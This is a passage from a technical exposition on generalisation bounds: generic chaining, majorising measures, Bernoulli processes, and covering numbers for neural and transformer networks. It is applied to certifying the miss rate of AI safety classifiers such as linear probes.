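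Since 2025 several groups have checked parts of this theory in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only when every step follows from its rules. *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (2025) uses covers whose radii halve at each step to prove the Kolmogorov–Chentsov theorem, which derives continuous paths from bounds on the moments of a process's increments. The proof assumes that the covering number grows no faster than a power of $1/\varepsilon$, and it does not need Dudley's integral. One reason for choosing this route was that others could reuse the covers and the chaining. The formalization also makes explicit a point that is easy to miss by hand, which is that a subset can need a larger cover than the set containing it if the members of a cover must belong to the set they cover. The covering number of the subset at $\varepsilon$ is still at most that of the larger set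 at $\varepsilon/2$.

*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) contains the bound most directly relevant to classifiers. It formalises the truncated form with constants 4 and 12 and the upper limit $c/2$, along with the norm bound behind the 0.063. Its chaining theorem covers the complexity without an absolute value around the signed average, because the argument controls deviations in one direction. A bound in both directions needs a further step, such as applying the theorem to the class and to its negative.

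A supremum over uncountably many functions may not be measurable, and then its expectation is undefined, a problem that textbooks tend to skip. Sonoda and colleagues' generalisation theorem for such classes therefore requires the functions to vary continuously with the parameters, so that the supremum can be taken over a countable set of parameters. The ramp loss of a linear probe meets this condition, but its 0–1 loss does not.

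Zhang and colleagues proved a more general theorem for sub-Gaussian processes, such as signed averages. In these processes, the difference between any two values has tails no heavier than those of a normal variable whose standard deviation is proportional to the distance between their indices. The constant is $12\sqrt2$, and the integral runs from zero to the diameter of the set, so the version by Sonoda and colleagues is sharper for a Rademacher complexity. Zhang and colleagues state the constant and the integrability conditions in full, noting that textbooks often hide or omit them. A numerical certificate requires a specified constant, although a statement about rates does not.

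The project took about 500 hours of supervised work, in which people planned the proofs and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of the roughly 30,000 lines of Lean. The riskiest errors were in the statements the team set out to prove. Three false statements survived the model's repeated checks until people found counterexamples. One of these statements used a rectangle to bound an integral whose integrand was not monotone. Dudley's proof uses the same kind of bound to pass from a sum to an integral, which is valid only because covering numbers fall as the radius grows.

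Two libraries now make such results reusable. StatsMLlib merges the two projects' code and includes a truncated bound for sub-Gaussian processes. FormalSLT, released in 2026, covers chaining up to entropy integrals. It also contains symmetrisation, contraction and bounds for linear predictors, which are the main steps in deriving the 0.063.

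## Talagrand's generic chaining and how tight it is

### Admissible sequences

Dudley's integral adds up the contribution of the longest link at each level. One function may have the longest link at the coarsest level and another at the finest, so the sum can be far larger than the total for any single chain. Suppose there are ten functions and ten levels, and the $k$-th function's chain contributes 1 at level $k$ and 0 at every other level. Each chain then totals 1, but the largest contributions at each level add up to 10. Talagrand's generic chaining adds up the contributions along each chain first and then takes the largest total.

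An admissible sequence is a sequence of finite sets $T_0,T_1,T_2,\dots$ in which $T_0$ has one member and $T_j$ has at most $2^{2^j}$. The limits are therefore 1, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then more than four billion. Let $d(g,T_j)$ be the distance from $g$ to the nearest member of $T_j$. The $\gamma_2$ functional of a class $\mathcal G$ is

$$\gamma_2(\mathcal G)=\inf\;\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\;\sum_{j\ge0}2^{j/2}\,d(g,T_j),$$

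where the infimum runs over all admissible sequences. The weight $2^{j/2}$ comes from Massart's lemma, which multiplies the length of a link by the square root of a logarithm, and $\sqrt{\ln 2^{2^j}}$ is $2^{j/2}$ times a constant.

Moving the supremum inside the sum brings back Dudley's bound, as van Handel (2015), in *Chaining, Interpolation, and Convexity*, points out:

$$\gamma_2(\mathcal G)\le\sum_{j\ge0}2^{j/2}e_j.$$

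Here $e_j$ is the smallest radius at which $2^{2^j}$ functions can cover the class. This sum agrees with the entropy integral up to a constant factor. It corresponds to spreading each $T_j$ as evenly as possible over the class, which *Chaining, Interpolation, and Convexity II* (2016) describes as the simplest possible construction. People still use it widely because they can compute each $e_j$ independently of the other levels.

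The proof that $\gamma_2$ bounds the Rademacher complexity is short. Standard proofs of Dudley's bound, such as the one in *Hastings' additivity counterexample via Dvoretzky's theorem* (2010), treat all links at a level alike, whereas generic chaining gives every link its own allowance, in proportion to its length. Let $X_g$ be the signed average of $g$ and let $\pi_j(g)$ be the member of $T_j$ nearest to $g$. Fix $u>0$, and call a link from $T_{j-1}$ to $T_j$ bad if its signed average exceeds $u\,2^{j/2}/\sqrt n$ times its length. By the same exponential-moment argument as in Hoeffding's inequality, a given link is bad with probability at most $e^{-u^22^{j-1}}$. Level $j$ has at most $2^{2^j}\cdot2^{2^{j-1}}$ links, so the probability that there is a bad link at any level is at most

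$$\sum_{j\ge1}2^{1.5\cdot2^j}\,e^{-u^22^{j-1}}.$$

The number of links grows doubly exponentially, but for large enough $u$ the probability that a given link is bad falls faster. The sum of these probabilities over all links is 0.17 at $u=2$ and 0.001 at $u=3$.

If there are no bad links, then every $g$ in the class satisfies

$$X_g-X_{\pi_0(g)}\le\frac{u}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j\ge1}2^{j/2}\,d\big(\pi_j(g),\pi_{j-1}(g)\big)\le\frac{(1+\sqrt2)\,u}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j\ge0}2^{j/2}\,d(g,T_j).$$

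The second step is the triangle inequality. Only now do we take the supremum over $g$, once for the whole chain, and for a nearly optimal sequence the last sum becomes $\gamma_2(\mathcal G)$. The starting point $\pi_0(g)$ is the same for every $g$, and its signed average has mean zero. Integrating the failure probability over $u$ then gives

$$\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G)\le\frac{4.5\,\gamma_2(\mathcal G)}{\sqrt n}.$$

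The 4.5 is an illustrative calculation from these steps.

### The ellipsoid

The standard example of a set for which Dudley's bound is not tight is an ellipsoid, and linear probes produce ellipsoids. If a probe's weight vector can have length at most 1, the possible lists of scores it gives to a sample form an ellipsoid, whose semi-axes depend on how much the activations vary in each direction.

Take the ellipsoid in $N$ dimensions with semi-axes $i^{-1/2}$, which is the set of points $t$ with $\sum_i i\,t_i^2\le1$. Apart from scale, it describes a probe on $N$ activations whose variance along the $i$-th principal direction is proportional to $1/i$. Let $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N$ be independent standard normal variables and consider the largest value of $\sum_i\xi_it_i$ over the ellipsoid. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is exactly $\sqrt{\sum_i\xi_i^2/i}$, and its expectation is close to

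$$\sqrt{1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1N}\approx\sqrt{\ln N+0.58}.$$

For $N=4{,}096$ the square root is 2.98 and the expectation is about 2.97. If random signs replace the normal variables, the supremum is 2.98 for every choice of signs.

Dudley's sum is much larger. *Simple and Sharp Generalization Bounds via Lifting* (Liu, 2025) gives its order as $\sum_j2^{j/2}a_{2^j}$, where $a_i$ is the $i$-th semi-axis. In this example every term equals 1, and there are 13 terms because $N=4{,}096=2^{12}$. The formula omits constants, so the ratio of 13 to 2.98 means little, but the sum does grow faster than the supremum. Squaring $N$, to about 16.8 million, raises the supremum from 2.98 to 4.15 and the sum from 13 to 25.

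A comparison of volumes confirms that each of the 13 levels contributes at least ½ to $\sum_j2^{j/2}e_j$. In its first $2^j$ coordinates the ellipsoid contains a ball of radius $2^{-j/2}$, and $2^{2^j}$ smaller balls can cover that ball only if their radius is at least half as large.

The sum along a single chain is smaller because no point of the ellipsoid can be far from all the sets $T_j$ at once. Let block $j$ be the coordinates from $2^j$ to $2^{j+1}-1$, and let $x_j$ be $2^{j/2}$ times the length of the part of $t$ in that block. This is roughly the term that $t$ contributes at level $j$ if $T_j$ resolves the coordinates before block $j$. By the definition of the ellipsoid, $\sum_jx_j^2\le1$. Any one of the $x_j$ can reach 1, so the largest possible terms at the 13 levels add up to 13. But the squares of the 13 terms for a single point add up to at most 1, so the terms themselves add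 up to at most $\sqrt{13}\approx3.6$.

Turning this sketch into finite sets takes work, and van Handel calls an earlier direct construction for ellipsoids "delicate". His own method, for convex sets, covers thinner subsets at each scale instead of the whole set, and it gives the right order of magnitude for ellipsoids.

He also discusses a slightly shifted octahedron in $d$ dimensions, for which $\gamma_2$ is of order $\sqrt{\log d}$ and Dudley's bound is of order $(\log d)^{3/2}$. An octahedron contains all weighted averages of its corners, just as tuning the weights in an average of several classifiers' scores produces all weighted averages of those scores. Cunningham and colleagues tuned such weights for pairs of classifiers. Averaging does not increase the Rademacher complexity of the scores, because the signed average over a set of mixtures is largest at one of the original scores, but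 it can increase the entropy integral by a factor of $\log d$.

### The majorising measure theorem

In 1974 Xavier Fernique improved Dudley's bound for Gaussian processes by using a probability measure instead of covers. Let $\mu$ be any probability measure on the index set, and let $\mu(B(t,r))$ be the weight it gives to points within distance $r$ of $t$. Fernique proved that

$$\mathbb E\sup_tX_t\le L\,\sup_t\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\ln\frac1{\mu(B(t,r))}}\,dr$$

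for a universal constant $L$. Points in a region with little weight have a large integral, so a good $\mu$ puts enough weight near every point at the scales where that point is expensive. According to *Majorizing Measures for the Optimizer*, Fernique coined the name "majorizing measures" because any $\mu$ gives an upper bound. He conjectured that the best $\mu$ always gives the right order of magnitude, and Talagrand proved it in 1987. Talagrand later replaced the measures with an equivalent formulation in terms of admissible sequences. In that form, the Fernique–Talagrand theorem provides universal constants $c$ and $C$ such that every centred Gaussian process satisfies

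$$c\,\gamma_2(T)\le\mathbb E\sup_{t\in T}X_t\le C\,\gamma_2(T),$$

with distance measured by the standard deviation of $X_t-X_s$.

The lower bound is harder to prove than the upper bound. Bednorz and Latała (2013), in *On the boundedness of Bernoulli processes*, explain that its modern proof combines two facts. Sudakov's lower bound implies that the largest of $m$ Gaussian variables at mutual distance $a$ is about $a\sqrt{\ln m}$, and Gaussian concentration implies that the supremum over a small piece of the set fluctuates little. Therefore, if the set contains $m$ small pieces that lie at least $a$ apart, the expected supremum over the whole set exceeds the smallest of the pieces' expected suprema by about $a\sqrt{\ln m}$. A greedy procedure then splits the set repeatedly, with each split either shrinking the diameter or lowering the expected supremum on very small parts, and the resulting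 partitions form a nearly optimal admissible sequence.

Fernique proved that Dudley's bound is tight for stationary Gaussian processes, in which a group of distance-preserving maps can carry any index to any other. Liu derives the general theorem from this special case by replacing the index set with long sequences of its members, in which each member appears with a fixed frequency. Permuting the positions carries any such sequence to any other, so the enlarged process is stationary and Dudley's bound is tight for it.

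### Random signs

Rademacher complexity uses random signs, for which $\gamma_2$ alone can give too large a bound. *Dudley-type bound for stationary Bernoulli processes* (Bednorz, Martynek and Meller, 2026) gives a minimal example. The expected maximum of $M$ independent signs is $1-2^{1-M}$, which stays below 1, while that of $M$ normal variables grows like $\sqrt{2\ln M}$. If 7,000 classifiers each miss a different one of 7,000 harmful exchanges, the largest signed average of their errors is almost always $1/7{,}000$. With normal variables instead of signs, it would be about 3.8 times as large.

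There are two easy upper bounds for signs. A signed average never exceeds the average of the absolute values, which is the $\ell_1$ bound. Replacing signs by normal variables increases the expected supremum, apart from a factor of at most $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.25$, so $\gamma_2$ also gives an upper bound. We can combine the two by writing every function in the class as a sum $g=g'+g''$, then applying the $\ell_1$ bound to the first parts and $\gamma_2$ to the second. Talagrand conjectured that the best such split is always tight. Bednorz and Latała proved it after the problem had been open for about 25 years. For a fixed sample, their theorem gives

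$$\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G)\asymp\inf_{\mathcal G\subseteq\mathcal G'+\mathcal G''}\left\{\sup_{g'\in\mathcal G'}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|g'(z_i)|+\frac{\gamma_2(\mathcal G'')}{\sqrt n}\right\},$$

where $\asymp$ means that each side is at most a universal constant times the other.

The first term does not use cancellation between positive and negative signs. In Bednorz and Latała's words, "chaining explains the part of boundedness which is due to cancellation". The truncated form of Dudley's bound is similar, since its term $4\alpha$ bounds the remainder of each chain by its size alone. But truncation removes only the finest links, while the theorem allows any split.

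The original proof is long. In some steps it replaces large coefficients with several smaller ones that have new signs, which makes the sums behave more like normal variables. In others it drops signs, which can only lower the supremum. Two shorter proofs appeared within days of each other in August 2026, one by an internal OpenAI model and the other in *A Bayesian Proof of the Bernoulli Theorem* (Liu and Zadik, 2026). Liu and Zadik treat the problem as one of estimation. They obscure a randomly chosen member of the set with Cauchy noise and show that the error in recovering it, summed over all noise levels, is at most a bound set by the expected supremum.

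### What finer chaining cannot do

Lower bounds matter as much as upper bounds for a certificate. If a class can fit random signs closely, its complexity is large, so any correct upper bound on it must be large too.

Generic chaining can improve only modestly on Dudley's sum. In a nearly optimal admissible sequence, the contribution of any one level is at most that of the whole chain, so $2^{j/2}e_j\le\gamma_2(\mathcal G)$ for every $j$. Dudley's sum is thus at most $\gamma_2$ times the number of levels with nonzero terms. On 7,000 exchanges, 0–1 losses have at most $2^{7{,}000}$ patterns, and $T_{13}$ may contain $2^{8{,}192}$ members, so only levels 0 to 12 can have nonzero terms. Replacing Dudley's sum by $\gamma_2$ can improve the bound at most 13-fold (illustrative), and at most 17-fold with 100,000 exchanges. This maximum factor grows logarithmically with the sample size. If the complexity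 is 100 with Dudley's sum, it is still above 7 with $\gamma_2$.

In Liu's application to statistical risk, Dudley's integral and the sharper method both give an error that falls like $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+1)}$ for ellipsoids with semi-axes $i^{-\beta}$ and $\beta$ just above ½. The sharper method again improves only the coefficient, from order $1/(2\beta-1)$ to order $1/\sqrt{2\beta-1}$, which is a factor of about 3 at $\beta=0.55$.

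Generic chaining also cannot repair a badly chosen distance. The dimension count for the linear probe on 4,096 activations used the distance between two probes' weights. A Gaussian process with that distance has an expected supremum of about $\sqrt{4{,}096}=64$ over the unit ball of weights, so by the Fernique–Talagrand theorem $\gamma_2$ is at least a constant times 64. At 100,000 exchanges, the resulting bound on the complexity of the scores is a constant times 0.20, whereas the direct calculation from the length of the weights gave 0.0032. The factor of 64 between these figures comes entirely from ignoring how the activations vary.

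The bound from the direct calculation is already nearly tight. If every activation vector has length exactly 1, the true complexity of the scores is at least $1/\sqrt2$ of that bound, by the Khintchine–Kahane inequality. The complexity term of 0.063 in the probe's certificate could therefore fall to 0.045 at best, unless we analysed the ramp losses themselves instead of the scores.

For 0–1 losses the same probe is a rich class, and this needs no deep theorem. If the activation vectors of 4,096 harmful exchanges are linearly independent, some weight vector produces any chosen pattern of catches and misses on them. Choosing the pattern that best matches their signs earns ½ per exchange on average. The other exchanges contribute zero on average, because their signs are independent of the choice. Hence

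$$\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)\ge\frac{4{,}096}{2n}.$$

With 7,000 exchanges this is 0.29. The certificate's complexity term is twice the complexity, so it is at least 58 percentage points (illustrative). With 100,000 exchanges the term is at least 4.1 points. The ramp loss gave 24 points at 7,000 exchanges, but only by counting narrow catches as misses.

The number is large mainly because some probes in the class have large gaps, not because of symmetrisation. Running the symmetrisation argument in reverse shows that the expected largest absolute gap in the class is at least $\tfrac12\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)-1/(2\sqrt n)$, or 14 points here. Negating a probe's weights turns its catches into misses and flips the sign of its gap, so the largest gap is the same size in both directions. On a typical sample of 7,000 exchanges, then, some probe in the class has a true miss rate well above its observed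 one, and a uniform bound must allow for it. The trained probe may have a much smaller gap, but that does not tighten a uniform bound.

The extreme case is a class that produces every pattern of errors on the sample, as large networks that can fit random labels nearly do. The bound for this class is vacuous, so a better one would help most here. But the set of all patterns looks the same from every point, because flipping the outcome on any exchange preserves all distances. Fernique's result for stationary processes then implies that Dudley's bound is already tight up to a constant for the corresponding Gaussian process, so generic chaining can improve it by at most a constant factor.

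### Constants and constructions

Most statements of these theorems leave their constants unspecified. A constant is known for the upper bound, but it is large. In the earlier example of thresholds on 7,000 exchanges, the random walk gave a complexity of 0.0095 and Dudley's formula gave 0.07. Evenly spaced thresholds form an admissible sequence that shows $\gamma_2$ is at most about 1.7, so with the constant 4.5 the generic chaining bound is 0.09 (illustrative). This is looser than Dudley's bound because generic chaining has a larger constant and no logarithm to remove in this example.

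The known constants for the lower bounds are far worse. Liu cites an estimate of 432 for the constant in Fernique's result on stationary processes, which means his version of the theorem guarantees only that the expected supremum is at least about 1/1,730 of the majorising measure functional (illustrative). For random signs, Liu and Zadik obtain a factor of $1/(80\pi)$, or about 1/250, in one step of the proof and leave the constant in the next step unspecified. A certificate uses only the upper bound, so these factors do not loosen it, but they mean that a large $\gamma_2$ proves little about a particular class unless it is enormous. Direct arguments, like the one that counts linearly independent activation vectors, give much better lower bounds when they are available.

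The other difficulty is finding a good admissible sequence. Talagrand's *Constructions of Majorizing Measures, Bernoulli processes and cotype* calls constructing majorizing measures in practical situations "a difficult question". Diaconu (2025), in *Admissible Sequences for Talagrand's $\gamma_2$-functional*, observes that researchers use $\gamma_2$ almost exclusively to bound the supremum of one process by that of another. This comparison avoids constructing a sequence. If the differences $X_t-X_s$ are sub-Gaussian at the scale of the corresponding differences in a Gaussian process, the expected supremum of $X_t$ is at most a constant times that of the Gaussian process.

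Diaconu builds explicit admissible sequences for a process that comes from random matrices. Her result bounds an easier quantity, the sum of the squared terms $2^j d(t,T_j)^2$, with constant 121,931,520. The square root of this constant is still about 11,000, and the square root of the sum is only a lower bound for the sum of the unsquared terms $2^{j/2} d(t,T_j)$. Work on learning tends to leave $\gamma_2$ abstract. *Shallow ReLU$^s$ Networks in $L^p$-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (2026) introduces it as a finer measure of complexity than the entropy integral, and *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data* (2025) extends generic chaining to dependent observations.

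Algorithms help only with classes small enough to list. *A polynomial time approximation scheme for computing the supremum of Gaussian processes* (2012) mentions a simple random method of drawing a few Gaussian vectors, finding the supremum for each and reporting the median. Its own algorithm is deterministic, and *The Dual Majorizing Measure Theorem for Canonical Processes* (2025) gives a deterministic algorithm for a wider family of processes. Both run in time polynomial in the size of the input, which is still too long when the input is a list of $2^{3{,}014{,}656}$ probes.

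The proof of the majorising measure theorem gives a greedy procedure for building a nearly optimal sequence, but the procedure uses the expected supremum over each piece of the set to decide where to split. For a neural safety classifier, computing these suprema means repeatedly finding the network that best fits random noise. A developer who could do this reliably could estimate the Rademacher complexity directly, without a chain.

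## Covering numbers of neural classifiers

In the earlier calculations, we could cover a linear probe directly because it has a single layer of weights. The second classifier in Constitutional Classifiers++ is a fine-tuned language model, in which each weight matrix acts on the output of the matrices before it. To apply Dudley's integral to such a network, we need to know how many networks it takes to have one close to every network that training could have returned.

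### One layer at a time

Consider a network with $L$ layers. Layer $i$ multiplies its input by a weight matrix $A_i$ and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and $s_i$ is an upper bound on the spectral norm of $A_i$. Let $h_i$ be the output of layer $i$ for one exchange, and let $\hat h_i$ be the output when matrices $\hat A_1,\dots,\hat A_i$ from a finite list replace the true ones. A ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so

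$$\lVert h_i-\hat h_i\rVert\le s_i\,\lVert h_{i-1}-\hat h_{i-1}\rVert+\lVert(A_i-\hat A_i)\,\hat h_{i-1}\rVert.$$

The first term is the error from earlier layers, which $A_i$ stretches by a factor of at most $s_i$. The second is the new error from replacing $A_i$. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the root mean square of this new error over the sample. Applying the inequality layer by layer shows that the error at the output is at most

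$$\sum_{i=1}^L\varepsilon_i\,s_{i+1}s_{i+2}\cdots s_L.$$

With twelve layers of spectral norm 2, an error of 0.001 in the first layer can grow to about 2 at the output.

We build the cover by listing approximations to the first matrix. For each of them, we list approximations to the second matrix that are accurate on the activations the first approximation produces, and we continue in this way to the last layer. The number of networks in the cover is the product of the lengths of the lists, so the metric entropy is the sum of the layers' entropies. We write $H(\varepsilon)$ for the metric entropy and $N$ for the width of the network, which is the largest number of activations in any layer.

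Maurey's argument, which gave covers for linear predictors with limited weights, also works for a whole matrix. Take the length of each neuron's vector of incoming weights, add these lengths over the layer, and let $b_i$ be an upper bound on the total. If the inputs have length at most 1, the activations that reach layer $i$ have length at most $s_1\cdots s_{i-1}$, and the layer's entropy is at most about

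$$\Big(\frac{b_i\,s_1\cdots s_{i-1}}{\varepsilon_i}\Big)^2\ln(2N^2).$$

The matrices before layer $i$ thus lengthen its list, and the matrices after it magnify its error. Let $\eta_i=\varepsilon_i\,s_{i+1}\cdots s_L$ be the layer's share of the error at the output. In terms of $\eta_i$, the layer's entropy contains the product of all the spectral norms except its own. The shares have to add up to $\varepsilon$, and the total entropy is smallest when $\eta_i$ is proportional to $(b_i/s_i)^{2/3}$. This choice gives

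$$H(\varepsilon)\le\frac{\ln(2N^2)}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^Ls_i\Big)^2\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L\Big(\frac{b_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^3.$$

The entropy is of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, so Dudley's integral gives a bound that decreases like $\ln(n)/\sqrt n$, but the factor multiplying this rate is where the difficulty lies.

### Spectral complexity

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved this covering bound and the generalisation theorem that follows from it. They define the spectral complexity of a trained network $f$ as

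$$K(f)=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^L\lVert A_i\rVert\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L\Big(\frac{\lVert A_i^\top-M_i^\top\rVert_{2,1}}{\lVert A_i\rVert}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2},$$

where $\lVert A_i\rVert$ is the spectral norm and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_{2,1}$ adds up the lengths of a matrix's columns. After transposition these columns are the neurons' incoming weight vectors. The reference matrices $M_i$ are fixed before anyone draws the sample. Since a fixed matrix needs no approximation, the cover only has to account for how far training moved the weights away from it. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network, the reference is zero. For residual networks, whose layers start out close to copying their input, it is the identity matrix.

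Applied to harmful exchanges with inputs of length at most 1, the theorem says that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every network and every $\gamma>0$,

$$R_Q(f)\le\hat M_\gamma(f)+\tilde O\Big(\frac{K(f)\ln N}{\gamma\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\Big).$$

As before, $\hat M_\gamma(f)$ is the share of the sample with a margin below $\gamma$. $\tilde O$ omits constant and logarithmic factors. The guarantee holds for all values of $\gamma$ at once, so the developer may choose $\gamma$ after training.

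An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on the product of spectral norms. Take twelve layers, 100,000 exchanges and $\gamma=1$, and set the constants and logarithms to 1. With zero reference matrices, each ratio in the sum is at least 1, so the sum contributes a factor of at least $12^{3/2}\approx42$. If every spectral norm is 1 and every ratio takes its smallest value, the complexity term is 0.13. Now raise every spectral norm from 1 to 2, keeping the ratios and $\gamma$ the same. The product rises from 1 to $2^{12}=4{,}096$, and the complexity term rises to about 540. (If the distances from the reference matrices stay fixed instead of the ratios, the ratios halve and the term grows by a factor of 2,048.)

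Large weights alone don't loosen the bound. In a 12-layer ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every weight multiplies every score by 4,096, so $\gamma$ can grow by the same factor and the bound stays the same. The bound loosens only when the norms grow faster than the margins.

Bartlett and his co-authors tested spectral complexity by training AlexNet on standard image collections, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The product of spectral norms closely tracked the excess risk, which they define as test error minus training error. The product kept growing during training after the excess risk had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth. Margins divided by spectral complexity also ranked the tasks sensibly, with the largest values for handwritten digits, smaller ones for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), and smaller still for CIFAR-10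 with random labels. Weight decay (a common way of keeping weights small) made no visible difference.

These experiments support spectral complexity as a measure of how hard a task is for the network. Bartlett and colleagues plotted margin distributions but did not report a value for the bound, so their experiments don't show that it is ever below 1. They also proved that the product of norms can't simply be dropped, because the Rademacher complexity of a class of ReLU networks limited only by that product is at least proportional to it.

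The product can be enormous in practice. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models while limiting how much each component could magnify a change in its input. Multiplying and adding these limits through the network gives an upper bound on how much the whole network can magnify a change. A model with 145 million weights and an upper bound below 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly. Matching the 39.4% of an ordinary model required raising the upper bound to $10^{264}$. As an illustration, a generalisation bound with a factor of that size in front of $1/\sqrt n$ would stay vacuous until the sample reached $10^{528}$ exchanges.

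Newhouse and colleagues also found that the model operated far from this worst case. Its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model. A layer-by-layer cover has to allow for errors that line up with the most sensitive direction of every later matrix, but actual inputs seem to be far from that alignment.

### Error inside a transformer

Developers build safety classifiers by fine-tuning language models that are transformers. A transformer reads $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one by a vector of $N$ numbers. In each of its $L$ blocks, an attention head computes a score for every pair of tokens. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head uses these weights to replace the token's vector with a weighted average over all the tokens. A feed-forward layer then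 transforms each vector separately. The models in the theorems below also shrink any vector longer than 1 to length 1.

This shrinking keeps the final score, and hence the margins, no larger than the length of the last weight vector, however large the matrices inside the blocks become. In a bias-free ReLU network, by contrast, larger matrices could at least bring larger margins.

Error also spreads differently, because each token vector enters the attention step in several places. A score is the product of two token vectors with a query–key matrix between them. If every token vector is off by at most $\eta$ and the matrix has spectral norm at most $B$, each score is off by at most $2B\eta$. After softmax, the absolute changes in the attention weights sum to at most twice the largest score error. The weighted average therefore moves by at most $4B\eta$, plus another $\eta$ because the averaged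 vectors are also off. One block magnifies the error by a factor of up to $1+4B$, times the norms of its other matrices.

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021) used this kind of argument to cover a whole transformer in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*. Their entropy bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with depth. They remark that this factor can be avoided if all spectral norms are at most 1, but its explicit form suggests that the norms would have to be smaller still. With every norm equal to 1, the factor is 5 per block, so an error in the first of twelve blocks could grow by a factor of $5^{11}$, or about 49 million, before reaching the output.

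The number of tokens matters much less than depth. An average changes by no more than the largest change in any of its members, so errors do not add up across tokens, and the cover only needs to be accurate on each token vector separately. The sample contains $nT$ token vectors, and the entropy of a linear layer grows only with the logarithm of that number. Edelman and colleagues tested this prediction by training transformers to find which three bits in a long random string determined the label. The number of examples required grew more slowly than the length of the string.

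In *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Trauger and Tewari (2023) derive bounds that don't depend on the number of tokens. They limit the sum of the absolute values of a matrix's weights and cover the matrix itself. If the total difference between two matrices' entries is small, their outputs are close on any vector of norm 1, so the size of the cover doesn't depend on the number of token vectors. They also trained a one-layer transformer on strings of 20 to 200 bits and found no trend in the generalisation gap as length increased.

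This improvement is probably a poor trade for a safety classifier. In an illustrative case with 100,000 exchanges of 512 tokens, removing $T$ from the logarithm lowers the bound by about a fifth. But the sum of absolute values can be up to $\sqrt N$ times the norm it replaces, or about 28 times at a width of 768.

### Counting ranks instead of norms

Trauger and Tewari distinguish norm-based bounds, which contain the sizes of the weights as factors and the number of weights only in a logarithm, from parameter-counting bounds, where the number of weights is a factor and their sizes appear only in a logarithm. Parameter-counting bounds have a large advantage for a deep transformer because the exponential factor $C^L$ also moves into the logarithm. Reducing the error at every layer by a factor of $C^L$ multiplies the number of grid points along each free dimension by $C^L$, which adds only $L\ln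 C$ per dimension to the entropy.

An $N \times N$ matrix of rank $r$ maps every input into an $r$-dimensional subspace, and it takes about $2rN$ numbers to describe, compared with $N^2$ for a general matrix. Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio (2024), in *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers*, showed that low-rank layers keep factors of rank and dimension from multiplying from one layer to the next. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) treats matrices that are only approximately low-rank, and its bounds for ordinary and convolutional networks range between parameter-counting bounds and norm-based bounds.

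Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, extended the method to transformers. They split each weight matrix into two parts according to its singular values, which measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. They count parameters for the part with large singular values and use a norm for the rest. An index $p$ between 0 and 2 sets the balance. At $p=0$ they use only the rank, and at $p=2$ they use the sum of squared weights. The guarantee holds for all choices of $p$ at once, so the developer can choose a separate index for each matrix after training.

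The table compares the leading factors given by Sakai and Imaizumi, where $C$ is the magnification per layer and $r$ is the largest rank. The last two columns are illustrative. They show the factor for matrices limited only in spectral norm, divided by $\sqrt n$, without constants and logarithms, for $N=768$, $L=12$ and $n=100{,}000$.

| Bound | Rank at most $r$ | Spectral norm only | Token length | $C=1$ | $C=2$ |
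|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | $C^LL^{3/2}\sqrt{rN}$ | $C^LL^{3/2}N$ | logarithmic | 101 | 414,000 |
| Trauger and Tewari | $C^LL^{3/2}\sqrt r\,N$ | $C^LL^{3/2}N^{3/2}$ | none | 2,800 | 11 million |
| Sakai and Imaizumi | $\sqrt{rLN}$ | $\sqrt L\,N$ | logarithmic | 8.4 | 8.4 |

The two older bounds can be tighter than this for some matrices, such as sparse ones, because the table converts their norms at the worst-case rate.

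Putting the logarithm back into the newest bound gives, for $T=512$,

$$\frac{N\sqrt{L\ln(nT)}}{\sqrt n}=\frac{768\sqrt{12\times17.75}}{316}\approx35.$$

This illustration sets the suppressed constants to 1. The bound is vacuous and would fall to 1 only at about 180 million exchanges. The $N^2L$ under the square root is a third of the number of weights in the model's 36 matrices, so when nothing is known about rank, this is in effect a parameter-counting bound. Even if every matrix had rank 1, the same formula would give 1.3.

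The true figure is probably higher, because the simplified theorem seems to omit the $L\ln C$ that arises from counting parameters. With $C=2$, including it would multiply the result by almost 3. The corresponding result for rank-sparse ordinary networks does have an extra factor of $L$ in the required sample size.

Sakai and Imaizumi compared how the bounds grow across BERT Miniatures, a public set of small trained language models with different depths and widths. They computed the leading factors from the trained weights and divided each curve by its value for the smallest model. Their factor grew more slowly with both depth and width than the one from Edelman and colleagues. The comparison does not measure the absolute size of the bounds, which they state are likely to be vacuous at these scales. The models were also released without the training losses needed to measure a generalisation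 gap.

The adaptive part of the method also made no difference, because the best index for every matrix in every model was $p=0$, which is plain rank. This is partly because the attention matrices in these models have rank at most 64 by design. For the feed-forward matrices, any gain from a positive index was smaller than the penalty it added through depth and width. The theorem also leaves out residual connections and multiple attention heads, which real transformers have.

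### Faster rates and VC dimension

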